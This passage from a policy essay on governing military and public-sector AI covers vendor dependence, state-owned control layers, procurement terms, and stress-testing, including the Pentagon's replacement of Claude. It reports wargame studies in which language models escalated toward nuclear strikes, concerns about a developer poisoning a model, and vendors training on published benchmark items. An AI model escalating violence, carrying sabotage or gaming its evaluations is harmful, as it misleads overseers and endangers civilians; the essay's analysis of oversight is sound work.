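A larger sample would not give the members authority over everyone else, because nobody elected them or can vote them out. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that a deliberative body often takes its legitimacy from a statute, which can also limit its purpose and duration. He does not want the assembly on values to meet continuously, because it would then compete with parliament. His reply answers the objection well enough if the assembly only gives advice, but less well if its decisions are binding. If a binding recommendation led to another Robodebt, the assembly would already have disbanded, and no minister would have to defend a choice that the law had required.

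Abiri's duty to adopt or justify therefore seems better than a binding vote in most cases. A minister would have to either accept the limit of two wrongful flags for each fraud and answer for the result, or reject it and tell parliament why. Parliament could strengthen the duty by delaying the system until the minister had replied.

### What citizens can decide about secret systems

Military AI is the hardest case, because an assembly that met in public could not see target lists or test results that reveal a weapon's weaknesses. Giving members security clearance would take time and exclude some of those chosen, making the group less representative. But many decisions about military AI depend more on values than on secrets, and citizens could publicly set a standard that people with clearance would then apply.

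| Subject | What citizens can decide in public | What requires classified facts |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Whether software may recommend individual people as targets | Whom a force is tracking, and how |
| Acceptable error | Whether the software must make fewer mistakes than trained analysts, and which mistakes count most | The error rate in a current campaign, and the conditions that cause failures |
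| Approval | Who must approve a strike, and how much time they need in ordinary cases | Whether officers followed the rule in a particular operation |
| Updates | Whether a new version needs independent tests before use | What the new version changed, and what weaknesses remain |

The split is sometimes unclear. Citizens can't sensibly choose a minimum time for reviewing a strike without knowing what harm delay can do, which depends on how quickly targets move and what they do next. The armed forces could give them declassified cases from earlier wars, or a realistic range of figures. The assembly could then recommend a minimum time and the exceptions to it, and a parliamentary committee with access to secret material would check whether commanders used the exceptions honestly.

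Citizens can deliberate on a system only if they know it exists. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts some temporary secrecy about surveillance but rejects "deep secrets", in which the state conceals an entire system. He argues that foreign governments can often discover a country's intelligence systems more easily than its own citizens can, so concealment may mainly prevent public debate. This is convincing for a platform such as Maven, which many officers and contractors use, but less so for a cyber weapon that would stop working once its target knew what to look for. Citizens could still set rules for such weapons as a category without learning which ones a state has.

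Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents might also help citizens deliberate on policy choices that depend on information governments cannot readily share. A citizen could explain her views to an agent, which would then argue for them inside a secure network with access to the classified facts. But she couldn't read the discussion, so she couldn't tell whether her agent had represented her faithfully or had lost the argument to another agent whose owner had told it to talk more.

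## Can the state take control of configuration from its vendors?

A limit that citizens recommend or a parliament passes has little effect if a vendor can change the model the limit applies to. A government can reduce its dependence on vendors by building its own controls around a vendor's model, buying the model on better terms, or running one that no vendor can withdraw. The Pentagon tried to change vendors in 2026 without preparing first, and its experience gives some idea of how strong the dependence is.

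### Controls that the state owns

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) divide decision sovereignty into six elements.

| Element | What the state controls |
|---|---|
| Policy | Which kinds of output may inform which actions |
| Routing | Which model, fallback or reviewer handles each task |
| Version | When a model changes, and whether to go back to an old one |
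| Constraints | What the system refuses, and when a case goes to someone more senior |
| Audit | What the system records, so that someone can review it later |
| Action | Who gives final approval, above all for lethal force |

A human can formally approve every strike even if the state lacks most of these powers. If training has made a model unlikely to suggest some option, an officer who relies on the model may never consider that option.

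Wei and Shu describe five ways in which a supplier gains influence over military decisions without any authority to command, none of which requires bad intent. It can write restrictions into its terms or train them into the model. It can update the model, which may change the model's errors and refusals. It can suspend access or raise the price, and the possibility of either strengthens its position in negotiations. It may also be the only party able to find out why the model suppressed an answer. Lastly, staff adapt to the tool. If a model summarises reports well but reads maps badly, analysts may gradually stop asking questions that need maps.

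One proposed remedy is to treat models as replaceable parts. Vendors would supply the analysis, while the state would own the software that routes requests, applies limits, requires approval and keeps the logs.

Suppose an officer asks whether a warehouse is a weapons depot. An input layer first labels the evidence, which is drone video from that morning and a three-week-old report from an unreliable informant. The state's routing software then chooses a model, which must answer in a fixed format, such as "probably a depot, 70% confidence, based on these truck movements". If 70% is below the force's own minimum, the routing software sends the request to a second model or an analyst. Then the force's limits apply, such as a rule that a lawyer must examine any case within 200 metres of a school. A reviewer can reject the recommendation, and only an authorised commander can decide to attack.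 The log records the model and its version, the prompt, the rules that applied, what each person did and what happened afterwards.

If the vendor withdraws its model overnight, the next request goes to another vendor's model, and the 200-metre rule, the approval step and the log stay the same. If no approved model is available, the force needs a slower fallback, such as analysts working from the labelled evidence. Wei and Shu propose that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

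Switching models would be less smooth than this suggests. When two models each report 70% confidence, one may be right seven times in ten and the other only five. The force would therefore have to check each replacement against past cases before relying on its existing minimum confidence level. Wei and Shu's argument is conceptual, and they report no test of the design. They derived it from a proprietary framework whose internal methods they keep secret.

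A company may also build and own the layer that is supposed to belong to the state. In the US military, much of the software around the model is Palantir's Maven, and Britain's defence ministry also relies on Palantir's architecture. A ministry in that position can easily replace the language model, but it has almost no ability to replace the integrator.

### What the state's layer cannot change

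Training shapes a model's answer before the state's software receives it. The software can reject the answer or query another model, but it cannot restore a fact that the model left out of a summary unless someone goes back to the original reports. Comparing two models helps only when they make different mistakes. If a model refuses a lawful request, the software can send it to another model but cannot make the first one comply.

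The Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic were partly about training. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's Soul Creates a Supply Chain Risk* describes the Pentagon's objection to the character Anthropic gives Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model" or train it to hallucinate on purpose, according to Fortune (2026). Tests would probably catch crude sabotage, but they are less likely to catch a slight tendency to underrate one kind of evidence, whether or not anyone intended it.

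A vendor that runs the model on its own servers, as OpenAI does for the Pentagon, can also keep controls that the state's software never touches. The Pentagon can add restrictions of its own, but it may be unable to remove OpenAI's filters, over which the company claims "full discretion", as Tillipman notes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*

### What the buying route decides

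US agencies buy AI in several ways, and the route largely determines which rights they start with.

| Route | Where the terms come from | What the agency can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial purchase | The vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy | Only what the vendor agrees to, often for more money |
| Add-on to an existing licence, such as Microsoft Copilot | The agreement for the original software | Little, without renegotiating the whole deal |
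| Order under a General Services Administration (GSA) master agreement | GSA's negotiations with the vendor | Little |
| Negotiated procurement | Talks between the agency and the vendor | The most under ordinary purchasing rules, but the process is slow |
| Prototype agreement, a kind of "other transaction" | Whatever the two sides agree | Potentially everything, with few default protections for either side |

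In 2025 the Pentagon used prototype agreements for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Such agreements can give the government very broad rights or let the vendor add restrictions, depending on who negotiates better. Tillipman argues that the public quarrel over companies restricting the government has distracted from a more serious failure, which is that agencies buying on commercial terms struggle to obtain audit rights, data protection and safeguards against dependence on one supplier. The Trump administration is also removing many general purchasing rules that no statute requires, which Tillipman notes leaves more to each negotiation.

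GSA has tried to solve this with one standard clause for many purchases. Its first draft, in March 2026, gave the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and overrode the vendor's terms, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. Suppliers objected, and in June GSA published a narrower version for comment. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new text retreats from the broad licence and lets vendors withhold trade secrets from required documents. The new text still gives the government ownership of its data and of custom developments, forbids vendors to train models on that data, and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours (PubKGroup).

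The licence attracted most of the attention, but permission for every lawful use does not by itself give an agency control over when the model changes. The agency needs more specific terms for that.

If the version is fixed, the agency keeps using the model it tested until it accepts a new one. In the earlier fraud example, Setting B wrongly flagged 0.5% of 990,000 honest claimants. If an unannounced update raised that to 1%, the agency would flag another 4,950 honest people, though nobody had decided it should. Fixing the version prevents this, but the old model gradually falls behind newer ones and may stop receiving security updates.

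Rollback lets an agency return to an earlier version when a new one is worse. The vendor has to keep the old version available, and the agency's other software must still work with it. Someone also has to notice the fault, so rollback is of little use without audit rights. These should let the agency run its own cases through each new version before accepting it, and see the vendor's test results. GSA's exception for trade secrets could weaken the right to see those results.

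Data rights determine what the agency keeps when it changes vendors. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* explains that GSA's March draft gave the government ownership of any version of a model that a contractor had adapted using government data, while the contractor kept the underlying model. The adapted version is of little use if the agency loses permission to run the underlying model. The prompts, test cases and logs may be more useful, because a new vendor can use them straight away. Exit terms should require the old vendor to hand these over in a usable format and keep the service running during the move.

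An agency has to ask for all this early. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out that safeguards are hard to add once an armed force has specified what it wants. The contract then settles what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for particular failures. They recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing methods. States should also be able to test suppliers' claims themselves or through an independent evaluator, rather than rely on suppliers' assurances.

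In *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, proposes a way to enforce such expectations. Companies could bid only if they met checkable criteria for compliance with the law of war, and they would earn extra points for features such as traceability. The contract would oblige the supplier to accept a new legal review whenever the system changed substantially, and to make any changes the review required. This would give the state a right to corrections after delivery, when the supplier otherwise has less reason to cooperate. Allenhöfer has a commercial interest in governments rewarding companies for careful design, but her argument doesn't depend on it. If bids compete only on price, speed and performance, a company that pays for extra testing is at a disadvantage.

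Neither publication measures whether better contracts have produced better military AI. Goussac and Boulanin found it hard even to establish how states apply their own principles when they buy. Contract terms such as audit rights also need capable people with the time to negotiate and enforce them. *Governance as a “Blocker”* warns that the US government is losing its purchasing staff to retirements, buyouts and job cuts just as the Pentagon gives those who remain more discretion.

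### How hard it was to replace Claude

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March 2026, Claude was the only language model publicly known to run on its classified networks. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that installing another model was easy compared with replacing everything staff and contractors had built around Claude and getting security approval for the result. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

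Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes the work of replacing Claude. Maven used prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software. The head of one contractor, RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Others deliberately delayed the change, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle.

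Users had also learned which of Claude's answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that after the change they would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. A common format for answers would not prevent this. A force would need to train its staff on the new model and review the model's early work more closely, which takes time even if the software is ready.

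The Pentagon nevertheless moved faster than some had predicted. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon was slightly past the 180-day limit it had set in early March, but most of the move had taken about half as long as the lower estimate for certification.

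Michael had pushed for the exclusion, so he had every reason to describe the replacement as a success. He did not say what it had cost or how much work the military had lost. According to him, Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. In March, insiders thought rival models might need months to come close to Claude in military work, according to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026). Both accounts could be right, because Anthropic's rivals had released new models since March.

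The episode suggests that a very large buyer that depends on a language model can still replace it, though the change can cause months of disruption. The Pentagon could order its contractors to cooperate, and several leading companies wanted its business, but a county benefits office has neither advantage.

Michael said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. By the end of August, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, offered Grok and ChatGPT alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Having several vendors makes the Pentagon less vulnerable if one threatens to withdraw. But each vendor still chooses how to train its models, and the Pentagon now has to test updates from all of them.

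For America's allies, a vendor's own government can disrupt a system as badly as the vendor can. Some NATO countries and intelligence partners had built Anthropic's models into platforms they share with the United States. The University of Oxford (2026) published an expert's warning that the US government's decision left these countries unsure whether they could keep using the models and who would pay to remove them. Wei and Shu suggest that allies agree on common rules for limits, logs and approval, so that each can use a different model.

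### Models without a vendor

A government can avoid some of this by running an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for others to download. The developer cannot withdraw or alter a copy on the government's own machines, and doesn't see what officials type into it. The government can also retrain the copy, which gives it some influence over behaviour that surrounding software cannot change. But retraining starts from whatever the developer taught the model, and the government may not know what data the developer used.

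The military's installed copies of Claude already gave it some of this independence, but it would eventually have needed a newer version. An open-weight model also becomes outdated, and its developer may decide not to publish the next one.

A publicly built model gives the state control over training as well. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released one called Apertus. They published its training data and methods along with the weights, so outsiders can examine choices that commercial vendors usually keep private.

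An open-weight model costs the government less than a public developer does, because somebody else has paid for the training. The government still has to pay for computers, security approval, testing and skilled staff. A public developer has to pay for the training too, and repeat much of it for each new generation. Both options have tended to trail the best commercial models, and Apertus did not match the strongest of them when it came out. An armed force that worries about falling behind an enemy may care a great deal about this gap, even if it matters little for sorting letters.

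National rules narrow the choice further. The Pentagon may not use open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and GSA's first draft clause would have prohibited any foreign components, including open-source data and research, as Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The June version replaced the ban with a preference for American language models.

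There is little evidence of how either kind of language model performs in important government decisions. The US company Scale AI adapted Meta's open-weight Llama 3 for military and intelligence users in 2024, but a product launch does not show how many people use a model or how well it works. There is better evidence for simpler systems. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, runs a fraud model with no recorded vendor and checks it against random selection. An agency with good records and a few statisticians can build a scoring model itself, so it has less reason to accept a vendor's secrecy about one than about a language model.

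### State control is not public control

All these measures move power from a company to the executive branch. Wei and Shu assign decision sovereignty to "a state or authorized military institution". In practice this usually means a ministry or an armed force, which doesn't have to be more open than the company was.

In the warehouse example, an armed force that owned the limits could reduce the minimum distance from a school from 200 metres to 50 one evening without asking anyone, and nobody outside would know. When Anthropic set the limit, the Pentagon had to ask the company to remove it, and the public found out when the company refused.

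The civilian cases strengthen this objection. Australia's government had most of the powers in Wei and Shu's table over Robodebt, and DWP has them over its fraud model, but those powers did not help the people these systems affected.

Moving control to the state still has some value, because ministers, unlike a company's chief executive, answer to parliament and voters. But the advantage depends on parliament knowing which settings exist and when they change, and state ownership of a software layer doesn't provide that information. The transfer would have to come with at least three duties.

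The government would have to publish the settings that express a policy: what the system may be used for, how senior an approving officer must be, what error rate is acceptable and who can change each of these. Some numbers have to stay secret, because an enemy who knew about the 200 metres could store weapons just inside that distance. In such cases the government could publish that the rule exists and the rank of the person who may relax it, and give the figure to a committee with security clearance.

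The legislature would also need a say over changes. It could list the important ones and require the government to get consent before making them. The list might include permitting a new use, letting a more junior officer approve a strike, accepting more errors or installing a model that has not passed independent tests. Other updates would not need consent, because a legislature that had to approve every update would soon approve them all without reading them. In an emergency the government could act first, but the change would lapse after a fixed period unless the committee confirmed it. Congress could attach the consent requirement to the annual defence bill.

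Finally, somebody outside the executive would need access to the logs. Wei and Shu's design records every recommendation and every human intervention, but the institution whose conduct is being logged keeps the log. An auditor who reports to parliament could hold a copy that the armed force cannot edit, and use it to work out how often reviewers reject a recommendation, how long they take, and whether either figure changed after an update. The purchase contract has to allow this in advance, because a confidentiality clause covering prompts and model versions could prevent the auditor from seeing records that the state already owns.

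## What would inclusive, stress-tested review consist of?

An auditor can learn from the logs that officers stopped rejecting the software's recommendations after an update, but only after the strikes have taken place. A review before use might find the fault first. Its main part is a stress test, an attempt to make a system or plan fail under hard but plausible conditions. The review is inclusive if outsiders join the vendor and the buying agency in choosing those conditions and judging the results, and if some of these participants would suffer from the errors. Weapons law, military testing and bank supervision each already contain parts of such a review.

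### Six steps

Suppose an armed force wants software that searches drone video for weapons depots. The officials responsible first write down what the software is for and how often it may be wrong. "Supporting analysts" is too vague to test, so they might specify that the software ranks buildings for an analyst, never ranks people, and marks no more than one civilian building in 200 as a depot.

The limit also determines how large the test must be. If the software makes no mistakes on *n* randomly chosen civilian buildings, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is under one in 200 therefore takes about 600 buildings without a mistake, and showing the same for clinics takes about 600 clinics. Fifty buildings without a mistake would only rule out an error rate above about 6%.

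Reviewers then choose hard scenarios. Operators can describe problems they face, such as a video feed dropping out or a commander wanting an answer in ten minutes. People who have lived in the area can point out ordinary activity that might look suspicious, such as a bakery taking deliveries at three in the morning. Engineers can add an enemy who parks military trucks outside a school to mislead the software. The scenarios have to be plausible. Any system would fail if all its sensors failed at once, so testing that case wouldn't help reviewers tell a good system from a bad one.

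Next, independent testers try to make the system fail. The vendor should not choose them, and their pay should not depend on the system entering service on time. They need to test the system as the force will use it, with its standing instructions, thresholds and data, because testing the model alone leaves out much of the configuration.

Someone will usually think the system isn't ready. They should write down why and what evidence would change their mind, and the official who approves the system should have to answer in writing. In Australia, ministers dismissed or ignored public servants' concerns about Robodebt. A written dissent alone doesn't stop a system, but it is harder to dismiss or ignore when a parliamentary committee will also receive it.

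The approving official should be senior enough to refuse the software and should not be running the project. If the software exceeds the error limit, for example by wrongly marking one civilian building in 120, the official must either reject it or ask whoever set the limit to change it openly. Otherwise the limit becomes whatever the software achieved. DWP ran that risk when it both set and judged the fairness test for its own fraud model.

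After an update, testers rerun the old cases to check whether any abilities have got worse. They also add new cases, since the vendor may have tuned the system to the old ones.

| Step | Legislators | Affected people | Operators | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use and error limits | Set the limits, or a range | Explain which errors do most harm | Explain what the job requires | Turn the limits into numbers that testers can check |
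| Hard scenarios | Require a minimum set | Supply innocent cases that look suspicious | Supply shortcuts and bad days | Vary the cases and calculate how many to run |
| Attempts to cause failure | Guarantee access and funding | Try their own cases | Use the system under time pressure | Lead the attempts |
| Dissent | Receive it and question the approver | Write it | Write it, with protection from reprisal | Write it |
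| Approval | Decide which official may approve | Advise | Advise | Advise |
| Repeat after updates | Define which updates count | Report new harms | Report changes in behaviour | Rerun old tests and add new ones |

A military can hardly invite civilians it may bomb to join its review, but refugees, aid workers and journalists who know the area could represent them, imperfectly. A benefits office can invite claimants directly, and a mini-public could advise it on the error limits.

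### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't test language models in a real nuclear crisis, so they use simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The team tested five models from three starting situations, with ten runs of each combination, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack.

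All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. This was true even in the scenario that began without a conflict, where GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Most of the models rarely or never launched a nuclear strike, but such strikes made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training. Its written justification for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept.

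Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, thought the alarm was premature. They repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training, and made changes that an ordinary user could make. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to think through de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57%, although this added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Each figure comes from ten runs of one model, and some escalation remained in every version.

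If 50 words can more than halve escalation, a different 50 words might increase it, and the integrator who writes the standing instructions may matter as much as the company that trained the model. Elbaum and Panter's result supports this at least as well as it supports their own conclusion that governments need not restrict such uses of language models. A review would have to test the standing instructions and repeat the test when someone edits them.

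Time pressure can matter just as much. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, against each other and against copies of themselves. The 21 games totalled 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

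GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline, so a reviewer who had tested only open-ended games would have recommended it as the cautious model. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of its games against those models.

Models' moves reached all-out nuclear war three times. Two of these cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more violent one. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne also calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", with fictional states and conditions for victory, and some of the aggression may come from models playing their assigned roles. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

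The largest of these tests comes from a Washington think tank and the military supplier Scale AI. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country that the model advised and some of the wording. They gave each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but chose actual use in fewer than 2%. The average rate of threats or use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

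The finding about repetition is more useful for designing a review. All five answers to the same crisis prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and on 24% of prompts the same model recommended nuclear threats or strikes in some runs but not in others. A tester therefore learns little from a single run. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 5% of its answers to a prompt, five runs would miss it 77% of the time, and a tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A consistent model isn't necessarily safe, since Gemini was the most consistent in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

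None of these experiments shows what would happen if an officer used the model. In practice a model is more likely to summarise reports or draft options than to pick one of five lettered answers, and the officer can ignore the draft. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they can't tell whether experts would have threatened nuclear force more or less often than the models did. When the models could answer "None of the above", they did so in 14 of 24 arms-control cases, each time proposing conditional cooperation, which was not one of the listed answers. The results apply only to the versions tested, and a system with its own instructions and documents may behave differently. The experiments are better evidence of what reviewers should vary (deadlines, wording, countries and repeated runs) than of what a model would do in a war.

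### Legal review of weapons that change

Most states already have a legal duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies when a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Its lawyers ask, for example, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

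Such a review covers part of the first step (intended use) and part of the fifth (approval). It isn't inclusive, because the state reviews its own weapon and need not consult outsiders or publish the result. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare", and a government that thinks it isn't could skip the review.

An AI system may change within a month of passing review, whereas a rifle will be much the same ten years later. Allenhöfer therefore wants contracts to require suppliers to accept repeat reviews. In her article for the Lieber Institute, a new review is due when the system's functions or qualities change "beyond a certain threshold", but she does not specify the threshold. Changes in function, such as a tool beginning to rank people as well as buildings, are easier to recognise than changes in qualities, because a retrained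 model may do the same job as before but make different mistakes.

The stress test could supply the missing threshold. Testers would run the new version on, say, 1,000 old cases, and the lawyers would reopen the review if the error rate passed the approved limit or if more than 20 recommendations changed. The second condition matters because a new version can make as many mistakes as the old one, but about clinics instead of warehouses. Updates that changed almost nothing would go through quickly.

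Lawyers can also influence a design before it is finished. Allenhöfer proposes that companies bring lawyers, ethics staff and engineers together at fixed points, such as when the requirements become final and before the system is tested for deployment. If they disagree, someone more senior must settle the disagreement before work continues. This would let people object while the design is still easy to change, though only people inside the company could do so.

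### Cuts to the Pentagon's testers

The Pentagon's operational testing office is the closest thing the US military has to an independent reviewer. Congress created it in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. Its director oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

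In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), issued on 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support. He cited an internal review that had found that the office did redundant work not required by law, and that this slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He put the saving at more than $300 million a year.

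The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, examined the effects a year later. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the Pentagon testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had risen to 45 by January 2026. Other counts of the original civilian workforce range from 82, in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), to 126. The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in the same year.

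The reorganisation streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, unfamiliar fields, or both. They feared that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. For about two months they also had trouble getting test data, because work had stopped at the contractor that managed it. These are staff members' accounts of a risk. GAO did not identify a weapon that failed because of the cuts, though such a failure would be harder to notice with fewer testers.

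The public can also see less. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They wrote that the Pentagon had still not given Congress any analysis to justify the reorganisation. The Pentagon answered that the cuts will save money (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Saving money is a reason to employ fewer testers, but it doesn't explain taking down reports the office had already written.

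The Pentagon's responsible AI division is also short of staff. GAO found that it had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished that April (Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI.

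Congress has loosened the testing rules. *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025) describes a Senate proposal for an "alternative test and evaluation pathway" that would rely heavily on companies' own tests. It would also blur the distinction between developmental testing, which finds design faults early, and operational testing, which checks whether a weapon works in combat. A later defence bill includes such a pathway for new capabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*.

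Supporters argue that the old process is too bureaucratic for software, and they have a point. In December 2025 GAO itself criticised the Pentagon's testing policies for not involving testers early enough or testing in rapid rounds. Software that changes every month needs continuous testing, which inevitably mixes the two kinds of testing, but government testers can do this as well as a company can if there are enough of them. The staff GAO interviewed also worried that the armed services might use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. In February 2026 the testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on that route.

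### Bank stress tests, openness and gaming

Bank supervisors have used a fuller version of this kind of review since the 2008 financial crisis. Each year the US Federal Reserve invents a severe recession. In the 2025 test, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The Fed collects detailed data on each large bank's loans and investments, and uses its own models to estimate the bank's losses and income over nine quarters. It then looks at how low the bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, would fall.

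The result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. Suppose a bank's capital starts at 12% of its risk-weighted assets and would fall to 8% in the recession. The bank must hold a buffer of 4 percentage points, plus a year's planned dividends, on top of the basic minimum of 4.5%. The Fed publishes the results for each bank. The bank doesn't choose the scenario or the model, and it regularly faces a new scenario. A vendor that tests its own AI model and gives the buyer a summary offers none of these protections.

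But for years the Fed published only partial descriptions of its models. Banks complained that their buffers changed for reasons they could not check, and in December 2024 their trade groups sued, arguing that the Fed had to seek public comment on its models and scenarios. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to do that, and to seek comment on major changes to the models before using them. In February 2026 it adopted that year's scenarios after taking comments. It also kept banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models before calculating new ones.

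Openness makes the test easier to game. A bank that knows the equations can move its money into whatever the model treats as safe without becoming any safer. If all banks copy the Fed's model for their own planning, they will share its blind spots. Michael Barr, the Fed governor who voted against the proposal, warned that it would weaken the tests.

The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant US mortgage companies, wrote its whole stress test into a public rule. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in 2015 that the regulator had never updated the model's parameters and that the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. The companies kept passing until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. The failure to change the test may have done more harm than its publication, but a model fixed in a formal rule is slow to change.

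Outsiders can't find a tester's mistakes if the test is secret. Jensen and colleagues published all their scenarios, prompts and answers, so anyone can check whether a question was badly worded. But a company could now train its next model on those questions, and a good score would then show little about how the model handles a new crisis.

The conflict would be smaller if a government published the error limits, the method for choosing scenarios, the results and all the old cases, but kept the next set of cases secret until the test was over. Claimants' advisers or retired officers could then criticise last year's cases in time to improve next year's. The vendor would know what kinds of failure to prevent but couldn't memorise the upcoming cases.

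Opening a test to comment doesn't guarantee balanced comments, either. A large bank can pay economists to go through hundreds of pages of equations, but few of its depositors could do the same. If a defence ministry published its test methods for comment, most of the detailed replies would probably come from vendors. For balance, the ministry would have to pay independent critics to review the methods too.

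### Whether a more varied group finds more faults

Affected people have a claim to be heard whether or not including them improves the results. The argument that it does often rests on a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which political theorists such as Hélène Landemore have used to defend democracy. Hong and Page simulated problem solvers searching for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a ring. Each solver checked the numbers at three fixed distances ahead, such as 1, 5 and 11 places, and moved whenever it found a higher one. Groups worked in relay, with each member starting where the last had stopped.

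Ten solvers chosen at random reached about 94.5 out of 100 on average, while the ten best individuals reached about 92.6. The best solvers tended to use similar distances, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random group will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best solvers.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both results in 2014. The theorem assumes that whenever one solver gets stuck short of the best answer, someone else in the pool can improve on it. A large random group will then nearly always contain the person it needs, while the "best" group is effectively made up of copies of one solver. Thompson argued that this almost builds the conclusion into the assumptions, and that the simulation shows the value of randomness in a search rather than diversity among people. Patrick Grim and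 colleagues later found that groups of the best solvers could outperform random groups when the numbers formed a smoother pattern, so that skill at one problem carried over to the next.

Thompson is right that a ministry can't use the theorem to decide whom to invite. A more modest point survives, which is that a new reviewer helps only if they know something the others don't. Suppose a fraud system has ten faults, and three excellent engineers each find the same six. A claimants' adviser finds only three, but two of them are new. Replacing one engineer with the adviser raises the total from six to eight. If all three of the adviser's faults were among the engineers' six, the total would stay at six.

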